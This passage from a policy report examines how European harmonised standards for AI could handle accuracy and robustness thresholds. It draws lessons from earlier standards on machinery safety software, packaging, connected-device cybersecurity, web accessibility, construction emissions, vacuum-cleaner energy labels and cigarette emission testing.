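Bisconti and Galisai would keep the work inside standardisation but divide it into layers. General standards would specify families of tests, the provider's duties and the form of the evidence, and sector standards would add the thresholds. In their example, a general standard describes how to test a system's resilience to unfamiliar data and the reliability of its confidence estimates. A clinical standard refers to those tests, sets a minimum sensitivity and specificity for triage within a stated range of illness rates, and requires reliable confidence estimates for specified groups of patients. A rail standard could use the same tests with entirely different limits.

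System A's accuracy depends on how many patients are ill, and stating the illness rate deals with this problem. The division also lets laboratories reuse their tools and experience across sectors. The introduction to prEN 18228 allows for the division, because it states that other standards or regulations can require specific risk management methods for a particular AI system.

Tamponi and colleagues make a similar proposal, based on their work on robustness. They want general standards to define shared principles and terms, and domain-specific standards to identify the relevant risks at each stage of a system's life and guide the choice of methods. They use two video systems to show why this choice depends on the use. A filter that selects safe videos for children should have high precision, meaning that nearly everything it lets through is harmless, even if it blocks some good videos. A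 system that looks for shoplifters may accept false alarms to miss fewer thefts. Tamponi and colleagues would also add a repository of benchmarks and good practice that providers could help update, which would keep the methods current. They describe the providers' contributions as informative, so following those contributions would give no presumption of conformity.

Standards for particular technical tasks are already being drafted. CEN's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the draft prEN 18281, on computer vision, as a way to make performance reports comparable and to help select metrics that reflect the intended use. But the same task can arise in very different sectors. Software that detects tumours and software that recognises faces at a border both analyse images, and an acceptable error rate for one is no guide to the other. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that documents on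 particular tasks will give much guidance on risks in context or on value choices.

Layering works best in sectors that already have a regulator and a tradition of setting limits, such as medicine, rail and aviation. Hiring, education and the award of benefits have no comparable set of accepted error rates, so a committee for one of these sectors would have to make the same value judgements that the general committee avoided. It might also be the same kind of private body, with the same doubts about its legitimacy. Bisconti and Galisai also warn that if the authorities for the sector and for digital technology do not cooperate, each may assume that the other is responsible for a particular check.

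### The providers' case for fixed numbers

Companies also have reasons to dislike this freedom. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with providers, reports a demand for concrete figures that would give legal certainty. Suppose a company developing system B follows the risk management standard and sets the system's minimum sensitivity at 85%. The standard does not specify acceptable risk levels, so an authority can still argue that 85% is not an "appropriate" level under Article 15. If the standard had required 85% and the Commission had cited it for that requirement, the authority would have to overcome the presumption of conformity.

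Letting providers choose the metric and threshold can also put careful companies at a disadvantage. A provider that sets its minimum at 95% may have to delay its product for a year, while a competitor with a minimum of 80% can sell immediately, and both can show that they met their own criteria. Buyers could correct this by comparing the declared figures, but only if the providers used the same metric and similar test data. A small company must also pay for the analysis behind its threshold, which it would not need to do if the standard set the number.

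A number that suits providers may still be a poor one. Once a standard requires 85%, a company has little legal incentive to reach 95%, even if better systems become common before the committee revises the text. An unsuitable number also does more harm in a standard than in one company's file, because every provider that follows the standard adopts it. With a pass mark of 95% overall accuracy, for example, the whole market would have reason to prefer system A to system B.

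The standard or a legal act could meet part of the demand by prescribing the metrics and a minimum level of performance for each, leaving the provider to set and justify any stricter threshold that its intended use calls for. This requires agreement only on what performance is clearly unacceptable, which is easier to reach than agreement on the best balance between missed patients and false alarms. Even so, sector committees would need time to agree on the minimum levels, and the duties for the systems listed in Annex III apply from December 2027. The German project for the general accuracy standard began only in August 2026, so the first providers will probably have to choose most of their thresholds themselves.

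## How earlier harmonised standards covered properties that could not be measured

Committees before JTC 21 also wrote harmonised standards for properties that nobody could test directly. The fields were safety software in machinery, packaging waste and the cybersecurity of connected devices. The committees set requirements on process or design instead, and the Commission cited at least part of the result in all three fields.

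### Software that must stop a machine

On a metal press, a sensor detects when a worker opens the guard, and a small computer then cuts the power. If this safety function fails, the worker may lose a hand. For the most dangerous machines, two harmonised standards, EN ISO 13849-1 and EN IEC 62061, therefore set a target of less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Both build on IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, which grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The target belongs to SIL 3, the highest level in EN IEC 62061.

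It is hardly practical to show by testing that software meets this target. Suppose the software fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−λt). To be 99% confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester has to continue until software with a rate of λ would have had only a 1% chance of lasting that long:

e^(−λt) = 0.01, so t = ln(100)/λ ≈ 4.6/λ

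For a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, testing would take 46 million hours, or more than 5,000 years. Testing many copies at once shortens this time in proportion to the number of copies.

| Target (failures per hour) | Level | Failure-free hours needed | One copy | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | 460,000 | 52 years | 19 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | 4.6 million | 525 years | 6 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | 46 million | 5,250 years | 5 years |
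| 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | 460 million | 52,500 years | 52 years |

The hours match those in Ladkin (2015), *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. They apply only if the software never fails during the test. After one failure, the tester would need about 6.6/λ hours in total, or 66 million for SIL 3.

Even running 1,000 copies for five years would not be conclusive, because the calculation assumes that test inputs have the same distribution as inputs in later use and that the tester notices every failure. Ladkin describes software whose developer had deliberately avoided any dependence on satellite navigation. When assessors switched on a device that jams navigation signals, the software soon stopped working properly. Years of testing without the jammer would not have revealed the dependence.

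Testers who repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate may still need an impractical amount of time to reach a very strict target. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies this method to data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first six repairs. Butler and Finelli set a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, about a thousand times stricter than the target for the press. By extrapolation, the testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach it, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

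*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with prior beliefs. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing.

The difficulty is smaller, however, for some safety functions that act only on demand, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor. If such a function may fail once in 1,000 demands, 4,600 demands without a failure are enough to show with 99% confidence that it meets that limit, and a laboratory can simulate that many. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not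 in every case. It concludes that standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and that a company that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

### Numbers for the hardware, techniques for the software

IEC 61508 and the machinery standards treat hardware and software differently. Electronic parts wear out or break at rates that manufacturers can estimate from experience. If the sensor on the press has a dangerous failure rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, the computer 1 × 10⁻⁸ and the power switch 4 × 10⁻⁸, the designer adds these rates to get 7 × 10⁻⁸, which is within the limit of 10⁻⁷.

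The software contributes nothing to this sum because IEC 61508 classes its failures as systematic, meaning that they come from design errors and not from wear. The software receives the same SIL as the safety function it performs, but Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, point out that nobody has to demonstrate that it achieves the corresponding reliability. The developer instead follows recommended methods. According to LDRA, which sells testing tools, IEC 61508 lists techniques such as static analysis (examining the code without running it) and rates each one for each SIL, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 also highly recommends statistical testing for validation at SIL 4, while recognising that it can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

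An assessor can check that the developer of the press software analysed the code, reviewed the design and tested each function. The Commission has cited both machinery standards, so a manufacturer gets a presumption of conformity for a safety function whose software reliability nobody has measured.

Specialists disagree about whether the techniques deliver the reliability that the SIL implies. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found "little hard evidence" that the recommended practices work. They were astonished that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what they could claim for a system built with the practices for a given SIL. Johnson, in *Safety Integrity Levels*, calls the reasoning circular. Engineers rely on a recommended process because they cannot measure the software's failure rate, but without that rate it is hard to measure whether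 the process works.

A development method's good record gives only limited assurance about the next system it produces. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a formula for an observer who starts with no opinion of the method. If the method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all of n projects, the probability that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next system falls short. The estimate also assumes that someone could verify that the first ten systems were sufficiently reliable.

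Littlewood and Strigini consider it reasonable in principle to demand stricter practices for more critical software, but they object to treating those practices as proof that the software achieves a particular failure rate. Some practitioners reject failure rates for design errors altogether because they think such figures encourage self-deception.

Field data could settle the dispute, and railways have more of it than most industries. Short's *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* found no accidents caused by unsafe failures of signalling systems developed to SIL 4 or its equivalent, over about 710 million hours of operation. But the SIL targets concern unsafe failures, most of which cause no accident and never become public. Short estimated their rate using British data on trains that passed a red signal, where about one dangerous case in 500 had led to an accident. Assuming one accident instead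 of none, to be cautious, he estimated between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour, compared with the SIL 4 target of between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸.

Short does not conclude that the systems missed the target, because he had data on only some of the equipment in service. With plausible guesses for the rest, the estimate falls to about 10⁻⁸. A clearer reason for doubt, also in his paper, is that the European standard for railway software prescribes the same techniques for SIL 3 and SIL 4, although the targets differ by a factor of ten. The techniques may well make software safer, but they cannot account for that difference.

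### Packaging that is no heavier than necessary

The 1994 EU directive on packaging waste required manufacturers to limit the weight and volume of packaging to the "minimum adequate amount" for safety, hygiene and consumer acceptance. Weighing a jar does not show whether a lighter one would have been adequate. Establishing that would require knowing how every feasible lighter design would perform and how buyers would react to it.

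EN 13428, the harmonised standard on this requirement, sets out a procedure. The company goes through a list of criteria, such as protection of the product, the filling process, transport and consumer acceptance, to find the one that prevents any further reduction, and documents the evidence. Suppose a food company that uses a 200-gram jar tries a 190-gram one and finds that breakages on the filling line rise from 1 to 6 per 1,000. It records the filling process as the critical point and keeps the heavier jar. An assessor can check the trial and the record.

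The procedure is weaker when the obstacle to smaller packaging is customer taste. A perfume maker could write that customers expect a large box and that a smaller one would hurt sales. EN 13428 lists marketing among its criteria, so the assessor has little basis for rejecting this answer, even if a box half the size would protect the bottle just as well.

CEN offered EN 13428 and four other packaging standards to the Commission in 2000. Belgium formally objected to all five and Denmark to four, arguing that the standards did not fully meet the directive. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 28 June 2001* (2001) dealt with each separately.

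| Standard | Subject | What the Commission found missing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 13428 | Prevention of waste | Requirements on hazardous substances | Cited with a warning |
| EN 13429 | Reuse | A minimum number of trips and a test method to check it | Not cited |
| EN 13430 | Recycling | A recyclable percentage by weight; objective consideration of problem materials | Not cited |
| EN 13431 | Energy recovery | A minimum calorific value; objective consideration of problem materials | Not cited |
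| EN 13432 | Composting | Nothing | Cited |

The decision is inconsistent about EN 13428. Its first article and a recital exclude only the directive's requirement to minimise hazardous substances, but a note in the annex also excludes the requirement on minimum weight and volume. That second exclusion would have left the standard's procedure for finding the minimum without legal effect. The note is probably a mistake, because the article is the operative text and the European Commission's *Second Standardization Mandate to CEN* (2001), issued five months later, mentions only the exclusion for hazardous substances. If so, the procedure gave a presumption of conformity despite the objections.

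The three standards that the Commission refused had a different defect. The directive requires reusable packaging to survive "a number of trips", recyclable packaging to allow recycling of "a certain percentage" by weight, and packaging meant for burning to have a minimum calorific value, but it gives no figures, and neither did the standards. For reuse, the Commission also objected to the lack of a test method. It therefore accepted a procedure where the directive names no quantity, but not where the directive requires one. EN 13432, which the Commission accepted without a warning, has a test scheme and numerical criteria for deciding whether packaging is compostable.

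The new mandate required CEN to fill the gaps. For reuse, CEN could take account of the type of packaging, such as wooden pallets or drinks bottles, but had to define test methods. For energy recovery, the Commission thought CEN could derive the minimum value from data and calculations already in the refused standard. CEN published revised versions in 2004, and the Commission cited them in 2005.

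It is difficult to tell how much packaging EN 13428 has saved, because lighter packaging also saves manufacturers money and they would have made some of the reductions anyway. EU legislators evidently saw the weakness in the perfume example, because the packaging regulation they adopted in December 2024 no longer accepts marketing on its own as a reason for extra weight or volume. The regulation also provides for standards that set maximum weights and volumes for the most common types of packaging, which replaces part of the procedure with numerical limits.

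### Connected devices without a security score

Since 1 August 2025, EU law has required many internet-connected radio devices, such as cameras, toys and payment terminals, to protect networks, personal data and money. No laboratory can measure how secure such a device is in general. A tester can try known attacks, but a device that resists all of them may still fail against a new one. The result also depends on the attackers' skill and determination.

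The three standards in the EN 18031 series break security down into mechanisms, such as access control, passwords and software updates, and provide decision trees for assessing them. A simplified tree for the settings of a home camera might run as follows:

1. Does the manufacturer intend the settings to be open to everyone? If so, access control does not apply.
2. Does the place of use already keep strangers out, as a locked control room would? If so, it does not apply either.
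3. Does the camera restrict who can change the settings? If so, it passes. If not, it fails.

The manufacturer documents the reason for each answer, and the assessor compares the answers with the camera. Two assessors should usually agree, because each question is about a feature they can see or try out. The requirement can therefore be verified without giving the camera a security score.

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* cited the EN 18031:2024 series in January 2025 but attached restrictions. The European Commission's *Guidance on the Application of the Harmonised Standards Series EN 18031:2024* explains the reasons for each restriction.

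The simplest restriction applies to the "rationale" and "guidance" sections in all three standards. Following them gives no presumption of conformity, because they explain risks and give examples but set out no specifications.

Another restriction on all three standards concerns passwords. Two clauses let a manufacturer give users the option of not setting or using a password. A camera could follow the standard and still be open to anyone who found it on the network. The Commission withholds the presumption of conformity if the manufacturer uses this option, but not if it makes every user set a password.

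For toys and childcare devices, the Commission restricted EN 18031-2, the standard on personal data, so that the presumption of conformity applies only if the device ensures parental control. The standard accepts several types of access control, some of which may not let a parent or guardian control access. The maker of a talking doll could therefore choose an accepted type that leaves parents unable to decide who connects to the doll.

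The most severe restriction affects EN 18031-3, which covers equipment that handles money. Its assessment criteria for software updates describe four approaches: digital signatures, secure communication, access control and other methods. The Commission considers none of them sufficient alone to protect financial assets. If the clause on updates applies to a payment terminal, its maker gets no presumption of conformity with the fraud protection requirement, however well the terminal is designed, and must have an independent body assess it. When the Commission issued the guidance, 24 such bodies were competent for cybersecurity under this law. Manufacturers unaffected by the restrictions may assess their own products.

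Except for the one on explanatory text, these restrictions concern permissive options or weak criteria that officials could find by reading the standard. None concerns the lack of a security score. The decision trees and criteria helped officials find the problems by spelling out which designs pass. If EN 18031 had only required manufacturers to choose and justify a suitable form of authentication, the problem of missing passwords would have appeared in individual companies' files, long after the standard was cited.

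The requirements have applied for little more than a year, too short a time to show whether they have made devices safer. CAICT's *EU*, a notice from a Chinese research institute, reports that a new European Commission regulation repeals the current rules from 11 December 2027. The Cyber Resilience Act, a broader law covering most hardware and software with a data connection, takes over on that date. The Commission plans to delete the references to EN 18031 from the Official Journal after the repeal, according to a Commission document on the change.

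### The standards for the Cyber Resilience Act

The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act appeared on 18 November 2026. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes it as a set of generic principles for managing cybersecurity from design to the end of support, and says more than 30 further standards are in preparation.

A standard can be published without being cited in the Official Journal. *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act*, an overview by the product compliance consultancy IBF Solutions, reports no plans to cite EN 40000-1-2, which covers the principles. Of the general standards, IBF Solutions currently expects the Commission to cite only Part 1-3, on handling vulnerabilities. Part 1-4 will contain technical security controls with different levels of implementation and will draw on EN 18031.

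Most of the presumption of conformity is likely to come from standards for particular products. In August 2026, ETSI began the approval process for 17 of these standards, which cover browsers, password managers, routers and other products (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). This division resembles the layered approach that Bisconti and Galisai propose for AI.

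This work is also late. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the standards bodies accepted the Commission's request in April 2025 and promised to deliver the standards at least a year before the Act applies, which would mean by 11 December 2026. But on 10 November the Commission extended the deadlines for all the product standards and some of the general ones by three months in total, and the general standards on technical measures are not due until 30 October 2027. Manufacturers would then have six weeks to implement them before the Act applies.

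### How far AI resembles these cases

Press software and AI are hard to measure for different reasons. Engineers agree on what it means for the press to fail to stop, and a long enough test in realistic conditions would be valid, so the only obstacle is time. For AI, specialists do not share a definition of robustness in general.

Many AI systems, by contrast, make errors far more often than press software is allowed to fail. If triage software is allowed to miss one ill patient in ten, a test on several hundred ill patients gives a useful answer. The 4.6/λ rule becomes an obstacle only for rare and severe errors. To show with 99% confidence that a system makes a dangerous error in fewer than one in a million decisions, a tester needs 4.6 million decisions without such an error. A computer could make that many decisions quickly, but somebody would have to find 4.6 million realistic cases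 and know the right answer to each.

JTC 21 could copy the machinery approach and require stricter development techniques for riskier systems. This worked for machinery in that assessors could apply it and the Commission cited the standards. Engineers with long experience of conventional software also supported it, and they could at least agree on what good practice was. AI developers have less experience to draw on, and their methods change faster. A list of techniques for AI would therefore deserve less confidence than the one in IEC 61508, whose effectiveness is still disputed.

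The packaging procedure most resembles prEN 18228, the draft on AI risk management. Under both, a company explains why it accepts a result, and an assessor checks the explanation. EN 13428 worked where a physical trial could support the explanation, as with the jar, and failed where the company could cite its own commercial interests. A provider of hiring software might similarly justify unequal results by saying that employers want a fast shortlist. JTC 21 could prevent this by listing reasons that providers may not use, which requires no measurement.

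The refused packaging standards show that a standard for Article 15 of the AI Act could also be refused if it specifies only a procedure. A procedure was enough for the "minimum adequate amount" of packaging but not for the "certain percentage" for recycling, and the Act's "appropriate level" of robustness could be treated like either. The committee can argue that the request for AI standards does not ask for a numerical level of robustness. CEN could not make a similar argument about reuse, because the Commission's mandate had asked for a minimum number of trips.

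Decision trees like those in EN 18031 seem most promising for human oversight. Article 14 names features that an assessor could check with a tree, such as whether a person can override the system's output or stop the system. The method works for passwords because security engineers have good evidence that devices without them are easy to break into. There is less evidence about which features help a tired operator notice a mistake. An assessor could use a tree to establish that a stop button exists and works, but not that anyone would press it in time, so Annex Z should not list such a tree as covering the effectiveness of oversight.

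Restrictions would also protect people less from faulty AI than from faulty payment terminals. If the Commission restricts a standard for biometric identification, the AI Act requires an outside assessment of the restricted part. For hiring software and most other systems in Annex III, providers assess their own systems whether or not a standard exists. If a restriction applied to hiring software, the software would lose its presumption of conformity, but no independent body would have to examine it before it went on sale.

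## Earlier cases in which the test was missing or measured the wrong thing

Some fields without a good test did not turn to requirements on process or design. W3C and the European standards bodies left requirements they could not test out of their website standards. Standards for construction products were delayed for many years by a lack of test methods. For vacuum cleaners and cigarettes, EU law adopted tests that laboratories could repeat but that did not reflect real use. Only the website and construction cases involve harmonised standards in the strict sense.

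| Field | What gives the test its legal force | Harmonised standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | EN 301 549 | Yes |
| Construction products | Product standards that refer to separate test methods | Yes, the product standards |
| Vacuum cleaners | A Commission regulation on energy labels | No |
| Cigarettes | A directive that names four ISO standards | No |

### Websites that users may not understand

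W3C, the international organisation for web standards, publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which have three levels, A, AA and AAA. Anyone who claims conformity with the European standard EN 301 549 must meet the first two. A 2016 directive requires public-sector websites to be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust, and the Commission has cited EN 301 549 for that directive. Authorities must therefore presume that a tax office's website is understandable if it meets the standard.

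When W3C's working group wrote version 2.0 of WCAG, it admitted only criteria that software could check or on which at least 80% of knowledgeable evaluators would probably agree. Version 1.0, from 1999, had made it a top priority to use the clearest and simplest language appropriate for a site's content, but two evaluators could easily disagree about whether a page on pensions was as clear as it could be. Under the reading level criterion in version 2.0, the author must instead offer a simpler version or other help if a text demands more than a lower secondary education. An evaluator can check the reading level with a formula, which typically uses the length of words and sentences. However, the criterion is at level AAA, so EN 301 549 does not require it.

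In June 2006, Seeman formally objected to W3C's claim that the draft addressed the needs of people with learning difficulties and cognitive limitations (Seeman, 2006). She argued that the criteria for understandable content largely ignored these people, and that web authors who believed the claim would not know to look for the better guidelines other groups had published. Seeman (2016) later recalled that almost 60 organisations and individuals co-signed the objection. *Testability Costs Too Much*, a List Apart article by a former member of the working group, identifies the testability rule as the underlying cause of the problem.

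The working group's co-chair, Vanderheiden (2006), responded in November by describing the group's work so far and addressing the concern that developers might meet WCAG 2.0 and think they had covered every cognitive need. Guarino Reid explained the reasoning behind the rule in a reply to a commenter. People who will do only what is required get a list of tasks they can be held accountable for, and everyone else gets a large collection of advice that goes beyond what can be tested. The group hoped that volunteers would write a separate note on cognitive, language and learning disabilities without regard to testability.

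This is a reasonable defence of the rule. WebAIM, which works on web accessibility, agrees that measurable criteria are easier to adopt in law and make conformance easier to determine. But the advice has no legal effect, and a website owner with a limited budget will probably start with what the law requires. The rule also failed to ensure that evaluators agree. In a 2010 experiment by Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper, 22 experts evaluated four web pages and fell short of 80% agreement on about half of the criteria.

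W3C kept cognitive limitations on the list of disabilities that WCAG 2.0 addresses, but warned in the final 2008 text that even content at level AAA will be inaccessible to some people, particularly those with cognitive, language or learning disabilities.

Later versions added a few relevant criteria. Version 2.1 (2018) requires, at level AA, that software can identify the purpose of common form fields, so that a browser can fill in a name or address. Version 2.2 (2023) restricts logins that depend on memory or puzzles, and forms that ask for the same information twice. The edition of EN 301 549 that the Commission cited in 2021 uses version 2.1, so it lacks the 2.2 additions. W3C also drafted the separate guidance that the working group had hoped for. Its *Making Content Usable for People with Cognitive and Learning Disabilities* (2019) notes that these disabilities are usually hidden and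 that people who have them may be unable to use content and may abandon their tasks.

The new criteria all cover specific website features. An evaluator can check whether a login offers an alternative to solving a puzzle, but no mandatory criterion tests whether people with a learning disability can understand a tax form. W3C has therefore added narrower versions of parts of the property to its guidelines, much as a committee could require robustness to image blur instead of robustness in general.

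### Construction products and the wait for a test

The EU's Construction Products Directive, adopted in December 1988, had six essential requirements for buildings and other works. The one on hygiene, health and the environment covered matters such as toxic gases from flooring and pollutants that rain washes out of building materials. According to a CEN technical report (2013), the harmonised product standards did not take this requirement directly into account, mainly because there were no harmonised European test methods.

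The standards instead carried a stock note warning manufacturers that other European or national rules on dangerous substances might apply and that they had to comply with those too. A flooring manufacturer that followed the harmonised standard could therefore still have to find out what each country required.

The European Commission asked for test methods on 16 March 2005, more than 16 years after the directive. Its mandate M/366, *Horizontal Complement to the Mandates to CEN/CENELEC* (2005), called for "horizontal" methods, which work across many types of product, for emissions to indoor air, soil, surface water and groundwater. The national standards bodies agreed to accept the mandate in May 2005, according to CEN's *Business Plan* for CEN/TC 351, the committee that took on the work.

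Chemists already knew how to measure the substances. The committee had to agree on the conditions, and for indoor air these include an imaginary reference room. A laboratory puts a sample in a ventilated chamber, measures how much it emits and calculates the concentration the product would cause in that room:

concentration = emission per square metre × area of product ÷ (air changes per hour × room volume)

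The reference room has a volume of 30 cubic metres, a floor of 12 square metres and half an air change per hour. If a floor covering emits 100 micrograms per square metre per hour, the concentration is 100 × 12 ÷ (0.5 × 30), or 80 micrograms per cubic metre. With one air change per hour, it would be 40. If a country set a limit of 60, the floor covering would fail at the lower ventilation rate and pass at the higher one. Laboratories could not produce comparable results until the committee had settled details such as the ventilation rate.

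| Year | Step | Years since M/366 |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Commission issues M/366 | 0 |
| 2010 | A product mandate still refers to methods to come | 5 |
| 2013 | Provisional method for indoor air (CEN/TS 16516) | 8 |
| 2014 | First provisional method for release into water (CEN/TS 16637-2) | 9 |
| 2017 | Full standard for indoor air (EN 16516) | 12 |
| 2023 | Full standards for release into water (EN 16637 series) | 18 |

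The European Commission (2010) wrote in the product mandate that manufacturers and authorities needed transparent ways to declare emissions, and that CEN/TC 351 would provide the methods.

EU law limited what individual countries could do about gaps in the standards. In 2014, the Court of Justice held in case C-100/13 that Germany had breached the directive by imposing extra national requirements on CE-marked products covered by harmonised standards. Germany also objected that the standards for wood flooring and sports surfaces had no method for assessing emissions of volatile organic compounds. The Commission refused the changes Germany wanted, and the General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed Germany's challenge in 2019.

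German authorities had been assessing emissions from flooring under a national scheme since the mid-2000s, so the long wait is not evidence that the measurements were especially difficult. Agreeing on one method for many products and countries probably took longer than developing a workable test for one product in one country would have.

### Vacuum cleaners tested without dust

From 1 September 2014, vacuum cleaners sold in the EU had to carry an energy label. Under the Commission delegated regulation that set the rules, manufacturers calculated energy performance from measurements taken with an empty dust receptacle (Mina, 2018).

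Dyson, which makes bagless vacuum cleaners, argued that the test favoured its competitors. Dust can clog a bag and reduce suction, so a cleaner that does well with a new bag may do worse when the bag is half full. According to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice asks General Court to re-examine Dyson case*, Dyson also argued that a reproducible test with a loaded receptacle existed. Dyson says that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, devised it and that consumer test organisations and manufacturers around the world were using it. The Commission doubted that different laboratories would get consistent results with dust.

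Suppose, using invented figures, that in real use a bagged cleaner consumes 38 kilowatt-hours a year and a bagless one 32. The empty test gives 30 for the bagged cleaner and 32 for the bagless one, with a reproducibility standard deviation of 1. The loaded test gives the right values on average, but with a standard deviation of 4. If two laboratories each test one of the machines, the loaded test ranks them correctly about 86% of the time and the empty test about 8% of the time. Averaging results from more laboratories would make the loaded test more reliable, but the empty test would rank the machines wrongly even more often. Dyson's complaint was that dust affects some machines more than others. If it affected them all equally, the empty test would be harmless.

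Dyson at first lost its challenge to the EU regulation on energy labelling. *Dyson's action for annulment of the regulation on energy labelling* (General Court of the European Union, 2015) reports that the company had failed to show that more reliable, accurate and reproducible tests existed. Reproducibility therefore became the decisive question, and Dyson bore the burden of proof.

The Court of Justice set that judgment aside on 11 May 2017, in case C-44/16 P. The directive on energy labelling required information on energy consumption during use, which the Court treated as an essential element that the Commission could not change in a delegated regulation. It held that the Commission had to choose a method that measures performance in conditions as close as possible to actual use, and that this required a receptacle filled to a certain level. The method also had to meet the requirements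 for scientifically valid results and accurate consumer information.

The Court sent two questions back to the General Court, which annulled the regulation on 8 November 2018 in case T-544/13 RENV. According to *The General Court annuls the regulation on the energy labelling* (General Court of the European Union, 2018), the reason was that tests with an empty receptacle do not reflect conditions as close as possible to actual use. The General Court treated the higher court's interpretation as a set of conditions and found that the Commission had not met the first. It held that this was "sufficient to conclude" that the Commission had disregarded an essential element of the directive (quoted in Courthouse News).

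The General Court therefore did not have to decide whether the test with dust was reproducible enough. Both courts held that a reproducible test is not enough if the law also requires realistic conditions. Neither held that realism outweighs reproducibility or that the Commission may use a test whose results vary widely between laboratories. If no test is both realistic and reproducible, it seems to follow that the Commission cannot adopt a method until someone develops one.

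After the ruling, consumers lost the label in early 2019, and no replacement was ready. Dyson then claimed damages, but the General Court of the European Union (2021) dismissed the claim. It did not consider the Commission's breach serious enough for compensation, partly because there had been real doubts about whether the test with dust was reproducible, although those doubts had not prevented the regulation's annulment.

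### Cigarettes with holes in the filter

The EU's 2014 directive on tobacco products limits the emissions from a cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 milligram of nicotine and 10 milligrams of carbon monoxide. It requires laboratories to measure these amounts with a smoking machine, following specified ISO standards. The directive defines emissions as the substances released when a product is used as intended.

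Most cigarette filters have tiny ventilation holes. When a smoking machine draws a puff, air enters through the holes and dilutes the smoke. Smokers cover many of the holes with their fingers and lips, and they take larger and more frequent puffs than the machine. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco* (Winnall, Haynes and colleagues, 2024) describes the settings of the ISO method and of a more intense Canadian one.

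| | ISO method | Canadian intense method |
|---|---|---|
| Puff volume | 35 ml | 55 ml |
| Time between puffs | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Ventilation holes | Open | Blocked |

Suppose half the air in each ISO puff enters through the holes in the filter. The machine then draws only 17.5 ml a minute through the burning tobacco, while the intense method draws 110 ml, about six times as much. If 80% enters through the holes, the ISO figure falls to 7 ml and the ratio rises to about 16. The difference per cigarette is usually smaller, because intense puffing burns the cigarette down faster.

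The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, measured all filter cigarettes sold in the Netherlands with a World Health Organization (WHO) method that blocks the filter's ventilation holes. According to RIVM's *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (2023), this method gave 1.7 to 17 times as much tar, 1.2 to 11 times as much nicotine and 2 to 15 times as much carbon monoxide as the ISO figures that manufacturers and importers had reported. Measured this way, all brands exceeded the legal limits for tar and carbon monoxide.

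| Brand | Tar, ISO method | Tar, WHO method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro Red | 10 mg | 28 mg | 2.8 |
| Karelia S Crème | 3 mg | 30 mg | 10 |
| Marlboro Prime | 1 mg | 17 mg | 17 |

The ISO method understates the amounts more for some cigarettes than for others. Karelia S Crème has less than a third of the tar of Marlboro Red by the ISO method but slightly more by the WHO method. Winnall and colleagues also found that, among 24 Australian products, cigarettes with more ventilation had lower ISO readings, but ventilation was not associated with the readings under the intense method.

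The intense methods are also imperfect, because smokers differ and do not always cover every hole. A result above 10 milligrams under the WHO method does not necessarily mean that the legislators would have banned the cigarette, because a limit is meaningful only with the test for which it was chosen. The Commission told the Court of Justice that the limits were based on measurement by the ISO method and might have been different with another one.

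In 2018 a Dutch foundation, Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, asked the national product safety authority, the NVWA, to take cigarettes off the market if they exceeded the limits when used as intended. The NVWA refused because the directive allowed only the ISO method, and the cigarettes met the limits under that method. The foundation went to court in Rotterdam, and the judges referred questions to the Court of Justice.

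On 22 February 2022, in case C-160/20, the Court held that the directive makes the ISO methods mandatory (quoted in the judgment that followed, Rechtbank Rotterdam, 2022). It found no reason to declare that provision invalid on health grounds, because it had to judge validity by the information available when the legislators adopted the directive in April 2014, and the studies presented to it were more recent. It therefore did not rule on whether the ISO method is realistic.

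The Court also held that the ISO methods bound manufacturers, who could obtain the standards, but not the general public, because the EU had not published the standards in its Official Journal. If the methods did not bind an individual, the national court had to consider whether the method being applied was suitable for measuring emissions when the product was used as intended.

On this basis the Rotterdam court ruled for the foundation on 4 November 2022. Nobody disputed that smokers cover holes that the machine leaves open, and the judges found that manufacturers had deliberately taken advantage of this. They concluded that the ISO method did not comply with the directive and that only the Commission could prescribe a replacement. Until it did, nobody could establish that the cigarettes met the limits, so selling them was unlawful. The judges ordered the NVWA to make a new decision that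 would lead to enforcement.

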